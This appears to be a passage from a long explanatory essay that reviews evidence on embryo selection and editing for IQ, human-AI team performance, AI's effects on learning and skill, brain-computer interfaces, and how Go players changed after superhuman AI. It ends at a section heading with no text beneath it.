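The published estimates disagree mostly because they assume different values of *r*. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) calculated a gain of about 11.5 points from selecting among ten embryos. They assumed that the relevant genetic effects were known and gave sibling embryos an SD of 7.5 points, equivalent to an *r* of about 0.7. Even so, they expected selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over fifty years. Hsu, assuming the accurate score he had forecast, said that choosing among ten embryos could yield a gain of a full population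 SD, or 15 points, though the formula gives about 13.

In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) simulated embryos from the genomes of 919 young Greek men who had taken cognitive tests. They used an existing genetic score that explained 4.3 per cent of the variation in the test results. The average gain was about 2.5 points with five embryos, a typical number for one cycle of in vitro fertilisation (IVF), and about 3 points with ten.

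Companies that sell embryo tests make larger claims. In autumn 2025, the American company Nucleus Genomics put up posters in the New York subway reading "IQ is 50% genetic". That figure refers to heritability, not to how much of the genetic part a test can predict. In September 2026, the company's founder announced a model that could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". The test doesn't change any DNA, and according to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), the 14 points are the expected gap between the best and worst of ten embryos. Parents without the test wouldn't pick the worst embryo on purpose, so the average embryo is a better comparison. By the company's own figures, the expected gain over an average embryo is about 7 points when parents choose from ten embryos and 5 points when they choose from five.

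Those numbers follow from the formula if the score is as accurate as Nucleus claims. The company says the score explains about 19 per cent of the variation between siblings, which makes *r* about 0.44 and the gain 7.1 points. The claimed accuracy needs independent checking. Nucleus tested the score on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry, using the UK Biobank's short reasoning test, and then adjusted the result upwards to allow for the test's unreliability. This kind of adjustment can be reasonable, since parents care about ability rather than performance on a noisy test. It may also explain part of the gap between 19 per cent and Gusev's ceiling of 14 per cent, which doesn't appear to include such an adjustment.

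| Estimate | *r* | Average gain from ten embryos |
|---|---|---|
| Hsu, forecast | about 0.8 | 15 points claimed, 13 by the formula |
| Shulman and Bostrom, effects known | about 0.7 | 11.5 points |
| Karavani and colleagues, score available in 2019 | 0.21 | 3 points |
| Gusev, current score | 0.22 | 3.6 points |
| Gusev, ideal score of this kind | 0.37 | 6 points |
| Nucleus, company claim reported by Freedom Bunker | 0.44 | 7 points |

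A week before the Nucleus launch, the American advertising industry's watchdog recommended that the company stop implying it could accurately identify which embryo would be smartest. Nucleus said it would appeal. Other companies sell similar tests, including Herasight, which screens embryos for height, longevity and IQ (Stein, 2026, *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits*).

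Even with an average gain of a few points, the result for any one child is very uncertain. Karavani and colleagues modelled average parents choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos, using a score that explains 15 per cent of the variation in IQ. The child's expected IQ is about 106, but the 95 per cent range is 88 to 125, and the chance of an IQ below 100 is about one in four. They also studied 28 large families with grown children. The child with the highest score for height was the tallest in only seven families. In five others, according to Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work*, that child was shorter than the family average.

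The gain shrinks further in practice. Older women produce fewer viable embryos, some chosen embryos don't lead to a birth, and parents who also want to avoid disease have to give up some of the gain in IQ. Selecting for higher IQ may also slightly raise the risk of autism and anorexia, because some of the variants linked to higher IQ are also linked to these conditions.

A gain of a few points would hardly matter to an individual researcher, though it could matter to a society if millions of parents used the tests. Hsu's loop requires much larger gains.

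### The claim of 100 standard deviations

In his essay, Hsu put the possible improvement in human intelligence at very roughly 100 standard deviations (SD). The calculation treats 10,000 genetic variants as coin tosses, each equally likely to raise or lower ability by the same small amount. In 10,000 tosses, the average number of heads is 5,000 and the SD is 50, so a person who got heads every time would be 5,000 heads, or 100 SD, above average. Hsu reckoned that the mathematician John von Neumann might have been 6 SD above average, so almost all of the possible range would be unexplored.

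Treating each variant as a coin toss doesn't match Hsu's account of the genetics, in which the harmful versions are mostly rare, making up perhaps 10 to 20 per cent of copies. At 10 per cent, the average person in his simple model carries 1,000 harmful variants out of 10,000, and the SD across people is 30 variants. Removing all of them would raise ability by 33 SD. At 20 per cent, the gain would be 50 SD. The calculation also assumes that all variation in ability is genetic. If only half is, these gains fall by another 30 per cent.

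That would still be far beyond any human who has lived, so the argument depends on whether the effects keep adding up, not on the exact number. Hsu has decent evidence that they add up among existing people. The IQs of identical twins who grew up together correlate at about 0.82 and those of ordinary siblings at about 0.47, while adoptive siblings barely resemble each other. This is roughly what we would expect if similarity rose linearly with shared genes. He also points out that few people carry any given pair of rare variants, so even strong interactions between them contribute little to the differences between people.

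Even if genetic effects on IQ add up between 70 and 145, that is weak evidence about what happens at 30 SD, because people differ by only a few SD and almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch. Further genetic changes could bring smaller gains, or the brain could reach limits on its size, energy supply or development time.

Hsu replies that breeders have gone this far with other species. In a maize experiment that has run for more than a hundred generations, breeders selected one strain for high oil content and another for low, and the two now differ by about 32 of the original standard deviations. Farm hens lay almost one egg a day, compared with about one a month for wild hens. These results are the best evidence for his claim, and they show that a population can contain much more potential than any of its members display.

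Oil content is much simpler than a working mind, though. Breeders also raised it gradually, and they could discard the plants that failed in every generation. Intense selection has often harmed animals in other ways, such as by causing leg problems in chickens bred for fast growth. A variant that slightly lowers test scores may be useful elsewhere in the body, and nobody has traced most of these side effects. I think the evidence only leaves open the possibility of large gains beyond the present human range, and 100 SD is not a usable estimate.

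### Editing embryos

Selection is limited to the genetic combinations that two parents produce, whereas germline editing could create new ones. The usual tool is CRISPR, which uses a short guide molecule to bring an enzyme to a matching stretch of DNA. Older versions cut both strands and leave the cell to repair the break. Newer versions, called base editors and prime editors, can rewrite a single letter or a short sequence without cutting both strands.

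People editing genes to raise ability need to know which variants cause differences in it. Changing a marker that is only inherited along with the causal variant would do nothing useful. For most of the genetic regions that affect test scores, researchers don't know which variant is responsible.

They would also have to make many changes at once. Hsu estimated that people one standard deviation apart in ability differ by about 40 variants, so a gain of 15 points might take around 40 edits, all to the right variants. If each edit worked 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all 40 would succeed in only about one embryo in eight. This figure doesn't account for unintended changes elsewhere in the genome, which become more likely with each additional target.

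Scientists have made large numbers of edits in animal cells. In March 2024, surgeons in Boston gave a patient a kidney from a pig with 69 edits. To produce the pig, scientists edited pig cells in a dish, picked cells in which the changes had worked, and cloned a pig from them. Of the 69 edits, 59 disabled copies of the same viral sequence, so a small set of guides could target them all. Edits to raise cognitive ability would need a different guide for nearly every site, and scientists could not responsibly use the cloning step to produce a person.

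The record in human embryos is worse. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. He targeted only one gene but still failed to reproduce the natural variant he wanted, and the edits seem to have differed from cell to cell. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. In 2020, Michael Zuccaro, Dieter Egli and colleagues used CRISPR in human embryos to cut a gene that can cause blindness when mutated, and the embryos often lost part or all of the chromosome carrying it. Base and prime editing should reduce this kind of damage, but they don't solve the problem of choosing the right targets.

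In a 2025 paper in Nature, Peter Visscher and colleagues used a model to calculate that editing fewer than a dozen variants at once could greatly lower a person's risk of some common diseases, if the editing were safe. A few variants have fairly large effects on certain diseases, which makes them better targets than the thousands of variants that each have a tiny effect on intelligence.

### Eggs from other cells and repeated selection

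Another way to get bigger changes is to select more than once before anyone is born. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* traces this idea to Carl Shulman in 2009. A laboratory would score a group of embryos, take stem cells from the best ones, turn those cells into eggs and sperm, combine them to make new embryos, and repeat the process. Each round would be a generation of selection but might take months instead of decades, so several standard deviations of change might be possible in less time than a child takes to grow up.

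The technique depends on making eggs and sperm from other cells. Japanese researchers have done this in mice, and in 2023 Katsuhiko Hayashi's group reported pups from eggs they had made from male mouse cells. Only seven of about 630 embryos became pups. Scientists have also made early precursors of human eggs and sperm. In 2025, a team at Oregon Health & Science University put the nuclei of human skin cells into donated eggs and induced the eggs to discard half of their chromosomes, as normal eggs do. About 9 per cent of the fertilised eggs developed for six days, and these had abnormal chromosomes. At that point, nobody had made a usable human egg from another kind of cell.

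If somebody succeeds, the number of embryos would increase first, but the formula shows that this helps less than it sounds. Repeating the selection matters more, but each round also shuffles the DNA and can separate markers from the variants they stand for. The score would become less reliable as the embryos became less genetically similar to the people in the original data. No embryo would grow into an adult between rounds, so researchers couldn't check whether the predictions were right. Mutations and other faults could also accumulate over months of cell culture.

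The same cells could help with editing. A laboratory could make a few edits at a time in stem cells, discard any cells with errors, and make an egg from a cell that had passed every check. The laboratory would not have to make every edit correctly in a single embryo, so progress in making eggs may matter more to Hsu's forecast than any improvement in the scores.

### Law and business

American law doesn't limit the traits for which parents may choose an embryo, while British law allows screening only to prevent serious disease (Progress Educational Trust, *Genetic screening of embryos may not lead to smarter babies*). *Three models for the regulation of polygenic scores in reproduction* (Munday and Savulescu, 2021) lists Australia, Italy, Switzerland and France among the other countries that allow selection only to avoid disease. Such rules may be hard to enforce. In December 2025, the Guardian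 reported that some British patients were getting their embryos' genetic data from their clinics and sending it to the company Herasight in the United States.

Doctors' organisations recommend more caution than American law requires. In December 2025, the American Society for Reproductive Medicine called polygenic embryo screening "a nascent and unproven technology" and advised against using it in clinics.

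Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo is illegal or effectively blocked in all the main jurisdictions. In the United States, Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration since 2015 from spending money to review such a trial, so nobody can get permission for one. Britain forbids clinics to implant an embryo with edited nuclear DNA. China made implanting edited embryos a crime after the He Jiankui case. The Oviedo Convention, a Council of Europe treaty, prohibits heritable changes in the countries that have ratified it. Germany has not ratified it but has its own ban.

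By the end of 2025, at least three American companies were working towards embryo editing: Manhattan Genomics, Preventive and Bootstrap Bio. Preventive had raised about $30 million. Manhattan Genomics and Preventive said they wanted to prevent inherited disease, while Bootstrap Bio was also interested in enhancement. None had announced a pregnancy. If editing for disease becomes safe and legal somewhere, the same methods will be available for other traits, though researchers will still have to find thousands of causal variants.

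### What newer AI models add

Hsu's compressed sensing is a fairly simple kind of machine learning by current standards, and much larger models now work on DNA directly. Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome, released in 2025, takes a stretch of DNA up to a million letters long and predicts how active its genes will be in different tissues, along with many other molecular measurements. Researchers can change one letter and see how the prediction changes. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, was trained on the genomes of a huge range of species and can flag mutations that evolution has tended to remove.

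These models could help to distinguish variants that have an effect from markers that are merely inherited with them. Editing needs this missing knowledge most. The models may also help with rare variants, which are hard to assess in association studies because so few people carry each one. AI can improve the editing tools too. The company Profluent used a model trained on proteins to design a new CRISPR enzyme, which worked in human cells.

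A model may predict that a variant makes a gene slightly less active in developing neurons, but researchers still need data from people who have taken cognitive tests to connect this to how well a person reasons. For now, better data would probably improve genetic scores for cognitive ability more than better algorithms would. The same simple methods produce scores that explain 40 per cent of the variation in height but far less of the variation in IQ, mainly because the samples for IQ are smaller, the tests are noisier and common variants seem to account for less of the trait.

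There is also a limit to how much machine learning can improve embryo selection. A perfect genetic score would have an *r* equal to the square root of heritability. If heritability is between 50 and 80 per cent, using such a score to choose the best of ten embryos would gain about 11 to 15 points, and no further advance in machine learning could increase that gain. For Hsu's loop to raise ability further through genetics, editing or repeated selection would have to work, and most of the obstacles to those are in the laboratory.

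## How AI assistance and brain interfaces change what people can do

AI assistants and brain-computer interfaces work on adults, unlike embryo selection and editing. As with calculators, people can perform differently with these aids than after losing them. Researchers have measured performance both during and after use, usually over hours or weeks rather than years.

### Teams of people and AI

The meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

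When the person was better than the AI, the pair outperformed both by 0.46 SD, but when the AI was better, the pair fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 SD. One team used the same experimental design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy alone and 69 per cent with the AI's help, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. People classified pictures of birds with 81 per cent accuracy alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

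A rough calculation shows how much the hotel-review pairs could have gained. If the person and the AI made mistakes independently, both would be wrong 12 per cent of the time (0.45 × 0.27), and somebody who always knew which one to believe would be right 88 per cent of the time. The real pairs were right 69 per cent of the time. For the bird task, the same calculation gives a ceiling of 95 per cent, and the pairs came much closer to it. Both ceilings are probably too high, because people and machines often find the same cases hard. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) builds a formal model from the correlation between the partners' errors and how well each one's confidence tracks its accuracy.

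*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that these experiments mostly used older systems that sort cases into categories, so the results may not apply to current AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) therefore repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or code, by pooling 1,955 results from 420 papers. It found much the same pattern. People with AI did 0.53 SD better than people alone, enough to move an average person to about the 70th percentile. They did 0.35 SD worse than the better of the two working alone, though only 171 of the results included a test of the AI by itself. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures need further verification.

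In the newer experiments, pairs made up of a person and an AI did better when each handled different parts of the task, though this is only a correlation. This division of work resembles the one Licklider proposed in 1960. Pairs can also outperform both partners working alone without dividing the task this way. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who adjusted a language model's stock orders did about 10 per cent better than the person or the model working alone, whichever did better. The experiment covered only three sets of demand figures.

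### Programmers and researchers

Software is especially relevant to co-evolution because AI researchers write a lot of it. In an early experiment, programmers with an AI assistant built a simple web server about 56 per cent faster than those without one. Becker, Rush and colleagues tested more realistic work in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), a study for METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from large projects they had worked on for five years on average. For nearly every task, a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI.

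The developers took 19 per cent longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed that it had cut it by 20 per cent. They already knew their projects very well, so an assistant had less to add, and fewer than half had used the main AI tool before. The study also tested the tools of early 2025, which were much weaker than today's.

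METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut completion times by 18 per cent for the returning developers and 4 per cent for the new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers the data unreliable. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. AI would probably have helped most on those tasks, so the true gain is likely to be larger.

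In a separate survey, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. People may use the time they save on tasks that were not worth doing before, such as building a dashboard their project doesn't need. METR staff, who knew how badly developers had misjudged their speed in 2025, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

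The gains may be larger inside AI companies. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that coding agents must have more than doubled the total output of Anthropic's researchers, if a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. His estimate depends heavily on that assumption, and Becker and colleagues had already warned that AI can make code longer without making it do more. Others at METR disagree with Kwa.

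AI probably speeds up most programmers now, but how much is unclear because the experiments are too compromised and the surveys depend too heavily on people's impressions.

### Chess teams

Chess players have worked with computers for much longer. In 1998, a year after he lost to IBM's Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both men could consult a computer. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. Kasparov's superior calculation gave him less of an advantage once both players had the same computer help.

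In 2005, the website Playchess held a tournament open to any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three computers, finishing ahead of teams that included grandmasters. Garry Kasparov concluded that weak players who used their machines well could beat a strong computer alone, and even strong players who used their machines less well.

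People could add something because the programs of the time calculated brilliantly but misjudged some long-term plans. Current engines have far fewer weaknesses of this kind. The best human players have ratings of around 2,800, while the top engines are above 3,500 on their own lists. The two scales don't match exactly, but the standard formula gives a sense of the difference. A player rated *d* points below an opponent can expect to score

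1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400))

points per game, which is less than 0.02 when *d* is 700. Somebody so much weaker than the engine will rarely know when to overrule it.

Correspondence chess players still work with engines, which the international federation's rules allow. They have days for each move, and they choose which lines to analyse and for how long. But nearly all top-level games now end in draws, so even a skilled player has little chance to change the result.

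Evidence from chess supports the finding that people contribute less as machines become better than them. But it may not show how long this would take in research, where people also have to decide which problems are worth solving. In chess, the problem is already set.

### What people can do after the AI is gone

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) measured performance both with and without assistance. Nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised with textbooks and notes, a second with GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third with GPT Tutor, which gave hints instead of full answers.

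During practice, pupils with GPT Base scored 48 per cent higher than the textbook group, and those with GPT Tutor scored 127 per cent higher. Everyone then took an exam without AI. The GPT Base group scored 17 per cent lower than the textbook group, while the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as the textbook group. GPT Tutor's instructions also included correct solutions and teachers' advice on common mistakes, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference between the tools came from the hints.

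A few minutes of AI help may be enough to lower people's performance once the help is gone. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave online volunteers fraction problems and let some of them use GPT-5, which already had the solutions. After about a dozen problems the AI disappeared without warning, and everyone tried three more alone. In the first experiment, the AI group solved 57 per cent of these and the control group 74 per cent. This comparison was flawed because the researchers excluded people who couldn't do easy problems, and weak participants with AI could pass this check by copying its answers. A second experiment screened everyone before the AI appeared, and the gap shrank to six percentage points, with the AI group solving 71 per cent and the control group 77 per cent.

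In the second experiment, participants who mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as the controls. The two groups had done equally well in the screening test, but they chose how to use the AI, so they may have differed in other ways. Payment didn't depend on getting the answers right, so some people may have stopped trying once they lost the AI's help. Liu and colleagues found more skipped problems in the AI group, although the difference was clear only in the first experiment.

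In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with an unfamiliar code library, and gave half of them an AI assistant. The AI group was not significantly faster, and it scored about 4 points lower on a 27-point quiz afterwards, which Shen and Tamkin report as a 17 per cent difference. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. The programmers without AI made more mistakes during the tasks and had to fix them, which probably taught them more.

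Screen recordings suggested that speed and scores varied with how people used the assistant. Four programmers who had it write all the code finished fastest, in under 20 minutes on average, and scored 39 per cent. Seven who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65 per cent. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose for themselves how to use the assistant. Shen did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, where Tamkin works. Anthropic sells coding assistants, so it had no obvious interest in finding a harmful effect.

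In all these experiments, people mainly failed to learn something new. There is less evidence that experts lose existing skills. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, with a confidence interval for the fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, as HMP Global Learning Network reported.

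If the patients were otherwise similar, the doctors missed about a fifth of the cases they would previously have caught. But this was not a randomised trial, so the patients, the workload or the choice of when to use AI could have changed at the same time. The doctors may also have become less attentive without losing any skill. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, drew a more reassuring conclusion from a different study of AI-assisted colonoscopy, by Okumura and colleagues.

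The best-known study of AI and thinking is much weaker evidence. In 2025, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab had 54 people write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools, while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. The ChatGPT group showed weaker connections between brain regions and had trouble quoting from essays they had just written. Only 18 people returned for the last session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had used no tools wrote with it. Liu and colleagues list this study among those limited by small samples. Brain activity would also be expected to fall during an easier task, and a fall doesn't show that anybody's brain got worse.

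### Assistance that improves learning

Some experiments have found that people learn more with AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), Contractor and Reyes gave some students access to an AI assistant while they studied, then tested everyone without it. They report that students who had studied with AI scored about 0.25 standard deviations higher, and that a smaller gain remained a week later. Some students broke the rules by using AI in the first test, and excluding those who admitted to it reduced the estimated gain to 0.15 standard deviations.

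*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such experiments, adds that the gains were concentrated among students who asked for explanations. Those who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains when they could no longer use it. Shen and Tamkin's programmers showed a similar pattern, although the two experiments found opposite average effects. The review also describes an experiment with 117 people in which ChatGPT improved essays but had no detectable effect on knowledge.

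Designers can build AI tools that help people learn. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022), some participants saw an AI's explanation but not its recommended answer, so they had to reach their own conclusion. They made better decisions at the time and learned more than people who were told only whether they had been right. A repeat of the experiment gave the same results. In 2025, Gregory Kestin and colleagues reported that Harvard physics students learned more in less time from a carefully designed AI tutor than from an active-learning class with a teacher. They tested students soon after the lessons, so it is less certain that the benefit lasts.

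Current AI can therefore raise or lower people's ability to work without it, and the effect seems to depend on whether they still do the difficult part themselves. An assistant that answers any question immediately makes that part easier to skip, and a student with a deadline has good reason to skip it.

### How a brain-computer interface works

Brain-computer interfaces start by recording brain activity. Electrodes on the scalp are safe but pick up a blurred mixture of signals from huge numbers of neurons. Surgery is needed to place electrodes on the surface of the brain, where they get a clearer signal, or in its outer layer, where they can detect individual neurons firing.

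Machine learning then turns the signals into a guess about what the person wants to do. To control a cursor, a patient might first imagine following a target across a screen. The program counts how often neurons fire near each electrode and learns how to convert those counts into movement. In a simple version,

*v* = *Wf*

where *f* is the list of firing rates, *v* is the speed and direction of the cursor, and *W* is a table of weights that the program learned from the practice session.

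Speech takes more work. A neural network estimates, many times a second, which sound the patient is trying to make. A language model then helps to choose the words. In effect, the program looks for the sentence that gives the highest value of

*P*(brain signals | sentence) × *P*(sentence)

The first term is the probability of seeing those brain signals if the patient were trying to say that sentence, and the second is how likely anyone is to say it. Some of the accuracy therefore comes from the computer's model of language. The computer can show the result as text or speak it in a synthetic voice. Other interfaces move a cursor or a robotic arm.

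Patients using brain interfaces can communicate much faster than they used to, though still well below the 150 or so words a minute of ordinary conversation. In 2021, Francis Willett and colleagues reported that a paralysed man could write 90 characters (about 18 words) a minute by imagining handwriting. In 2023, Willett's group decoded attempted speech from a woman with motor neurone disease at 62 words a minute, with about one word in four wrong. A group in San Francisco reached 78 words a minute that year, with a similar error rate but a vocabulary of only about a thousand words. In 2024, a team at the University of California, Davis, decoded 97.5 per cent of words correctly from a much larger vocabulary, at about 32 words a minute.

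Neuralink put its first brain implant in a person in January 2024. The implant has 1,024 electrodes on flexible threads, and many of the first patient's threads slipped out of place, though he could still control a computer. By September 2025, 12 people had the implant. Synchron avoids opening the skull by placing electrodes in a blood vessel beside the brain, but this gives a coarser signal. Precision Neuroscience makes a thin film that lies on the brain's surface, and American regulators cleared it in 2025 for up to 30 days of use. For now, these companies are mainly trying to help patients.

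Merge Labs, co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI, has been more open about its interest in connecting people with AI. In January 2026, it announced about $250 million in funding from investors including OpenAI. It hopes to use molecules to detect brain activity and ultrasound to carry signals, which would avoid putting electrodes in brain tissue. The announcement described a research programme rather than a finished device.

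### Whether a faster link would let people keep up

Musk argues that people risk falling behind AI because they communicate so slowly. A computer can exchange billions of bits a second, far more than a person typing on a phone with two thumbs. He thinks a direct link to the brain could make human communication many times faster and allow a kind of merger between people and AI.

The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister (2025) think the slow part is the brain itself. They estimated how many bits of information people produce or take in per second during different tasks. One bit is a choice between two equally likely options. A fast typist types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. People who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded must first memorise which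 of about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements it is in, which is 65 bits of information. A champion can do this in about 5.5 seconds, or about 12 bits a second. Other tasks gave similar figures, but the eyes take in about a billion bits a second, and the brain discards nearly all of it.

If Zheng and Meister are right, a healthy person would gain little from a faster brain interface because they have no more information to send through it. They suggest that a telephone would serve Musk just as well. Neuralink's results are consistent with this. Its first patient reached 8 bits a second in a test of cursor control, while the company's engineers managed about 10 with an ordinary mouse. By the same reckoning, speech carries about 5 bits a second at 62 words a minute and about 13 at a natural 160. A perfect speech interface would greatly help someone who can't talk, but it wouldn't let anyone else communicate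 faster than they already can by speaking.

The figure of 10 bits depends on what one counts. Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski have objected that it leaves out much of the information the brain uses to control movement, for example in the constant small corrections people make as they handle objects. The figure also measures behaviour rather than thought. Someone might picture a machine in far more detail than she could describe in a minute, and a future device might be able to read that picture directly. Nobody has shown that this would work, or that people have useful thoughts much faster than they can express them.

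The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised further problems in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which *SRG 4*, a reading group's guide, summarises. Implants carry substantial health risks, and they have to improve on eyes, ears and hands, which already work well. Sending knowledge straight into somebody's head is also hard, because each brain represents concepts in its own way and one brain's activity would not make sense to another without translation. Even a person who received an AI's answer instantly would still need time to understand it.

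The bandwidth argument for keeping up with AI is therefore weak, though brain interfaces might enhance people in other ways. In 2018, Robert Hampson and colleagues stimulated the hippocampus of a few epilepsy patients with patterns based on their own brain activity, and the patients' scores on memory tests rose by about 35 per cent. Such a device would improve what the brain does rather than how fast it communicates. The patients already had electrodes for their treatment and many had memory problems, so the result is weak evidence that healthy researchers would benefit.

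### When assistance is enhancement and when it is replacement

One way to tell enhancement from replacement is whether people keep the ability when they lose the aid. By this test, Kestin's tutor enhanced students and GPT Base did not. Shen and Tamkin cite a study that compared AI to an "exoskeleton" for consultants without technical training, because they lost their new technical abilities when they stopped using it. But the test is too strict to use alone. A patient who speaks through an implant can't speak when it is off, yet the implant hasn't replaced him, because he still decides what to say.

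Comparing the pair with both the person alone and the machine alone helps show whether the machine enhances or replaces the person. If the pair does better than either, the machine enhances the person in Engelbart's sense, even if the gain ends when the person stops using it. If the pair does no better than the machine, the machine has replaced the person at that task, even if the person still approves the result. The hotel-review experiment is an example of replacement, since people scored higher with AI than without it, but the AI scored higher still on its own.

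AI can replace and enhance the same person at once. It may take over an engineer's coding while making her a better software designer, if she has ideas that it lacks. Tong (2026) argues in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* that gains last when AI works as an internal part of a person's own thinking. That may be true of an aid that is always available, but the person still has to contribute something, and often that is her unaided skill. For example, a programmer who never learns to find errors will be less able to catch the AI's.

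Most studies of programmers can't show whether AI is enhancing them or doing their work. METR compared developers with AI to developers without it, but not to an AI working alone. As AI agents take on longer tasks, the comparison with AI alone will become the important one for deciding whether AI is enhancing its own designers or doing their work.

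## How changes in people return to the AI

AI assistants change the people who use them, and those people produce much of the material that developers use to build the next AI. Developers train an AI on the text people write, the games they play and the ratings they give to answers. People change as they use that AI, and developers then train another AI on what the changed people produce. This circuit is complete if the second AI turns out differently than it would have if people had stayed the same.

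The board game Go is a good first example because players have recorded their games for centuries and programs can now evaluate every move.

### Go programs and the people who learned from them

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. They try to surround territory, and they capture a group of enemy stones by filling the last empty point next to it.

Google DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of strong human players from about 30 million positions in games played online. It then improved by playing against versions of itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. The players in those online games had not learned from superhuman AI, so AlphaGo was trained on human play that such AI had not yet changed.

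DeepMind soon stopped training its Go programs on human games. AlphaGo Zero, announced in 2017, started with only the rules and learned entirely from self-play. After three days of training, it won 100 games to nil against the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. KataGo, a very strong program that anyone can download, also learns by self-play, so human players can now get better without making these programs any better.

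They did get better. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, used KataGo to judge 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. Each move scored

quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

One measure of a Go player's move compares it with the choice of KataGo, an AI program. If KataGo's move would win 55 per cent of the time and the player's 52 per cent, the player's move scores 97 out of 100. The average score barely changed for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016. Tournament players choose their moves without a computer, so they had become better at playing unaided.

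Players also departed from known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues called a move novel if it was the first in its game to produce a sequence that no earlier game contained. Before superhuman AI, novel moves scored on average about 0.61 points below other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, other moves improved by 0.60 points and novel ones by 1.11, which left novel moves only 0.09 points behind.

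Memorising the programs' moves can't fully explain why players' moves improved. Quality also rose among the roughly 60 per cent of moves that differed from KataGo's choice. It rose in moves 21 to 50 too, although 99 per cent of games had left every known sequence by move 21.

The study can't establish that AI caused the improvement through novelty, and Shin and colleagues leave that question open. It also uses KataGo to score play, so players who picked up the programs' habits would score higher even where those habits were mistaken.

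Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured a change in playing style that doesn't depend on who is winning. They used KataGo to estimate how strongly the fates of different groups and contested areas depend on each other. This tension, as they call it, is high when one move can affect several fights at once. In professional games, tension peaked between 2016 and 2019 and then settled above its old level, close to that of the programs. But it began to rise around 2008, when programs were still much weaker than professionals, so AI may not have started the trend.

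The change in openings looks smaller over a longer period. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026), a review, reports that superhuman AI disrupted openings only modestly and briefly compared with four centuries of play. Diversity peaked in the early 1980s and had declined well before AlphaGo, as many small communities of players merged into a few large ones. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* likewise finds that openings became more concentrated in the internet era. Shin and colleagues' data end in 2021, so the novelty they found may have been partly a burst of experimentation.

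### A weakness that people learned to exploit

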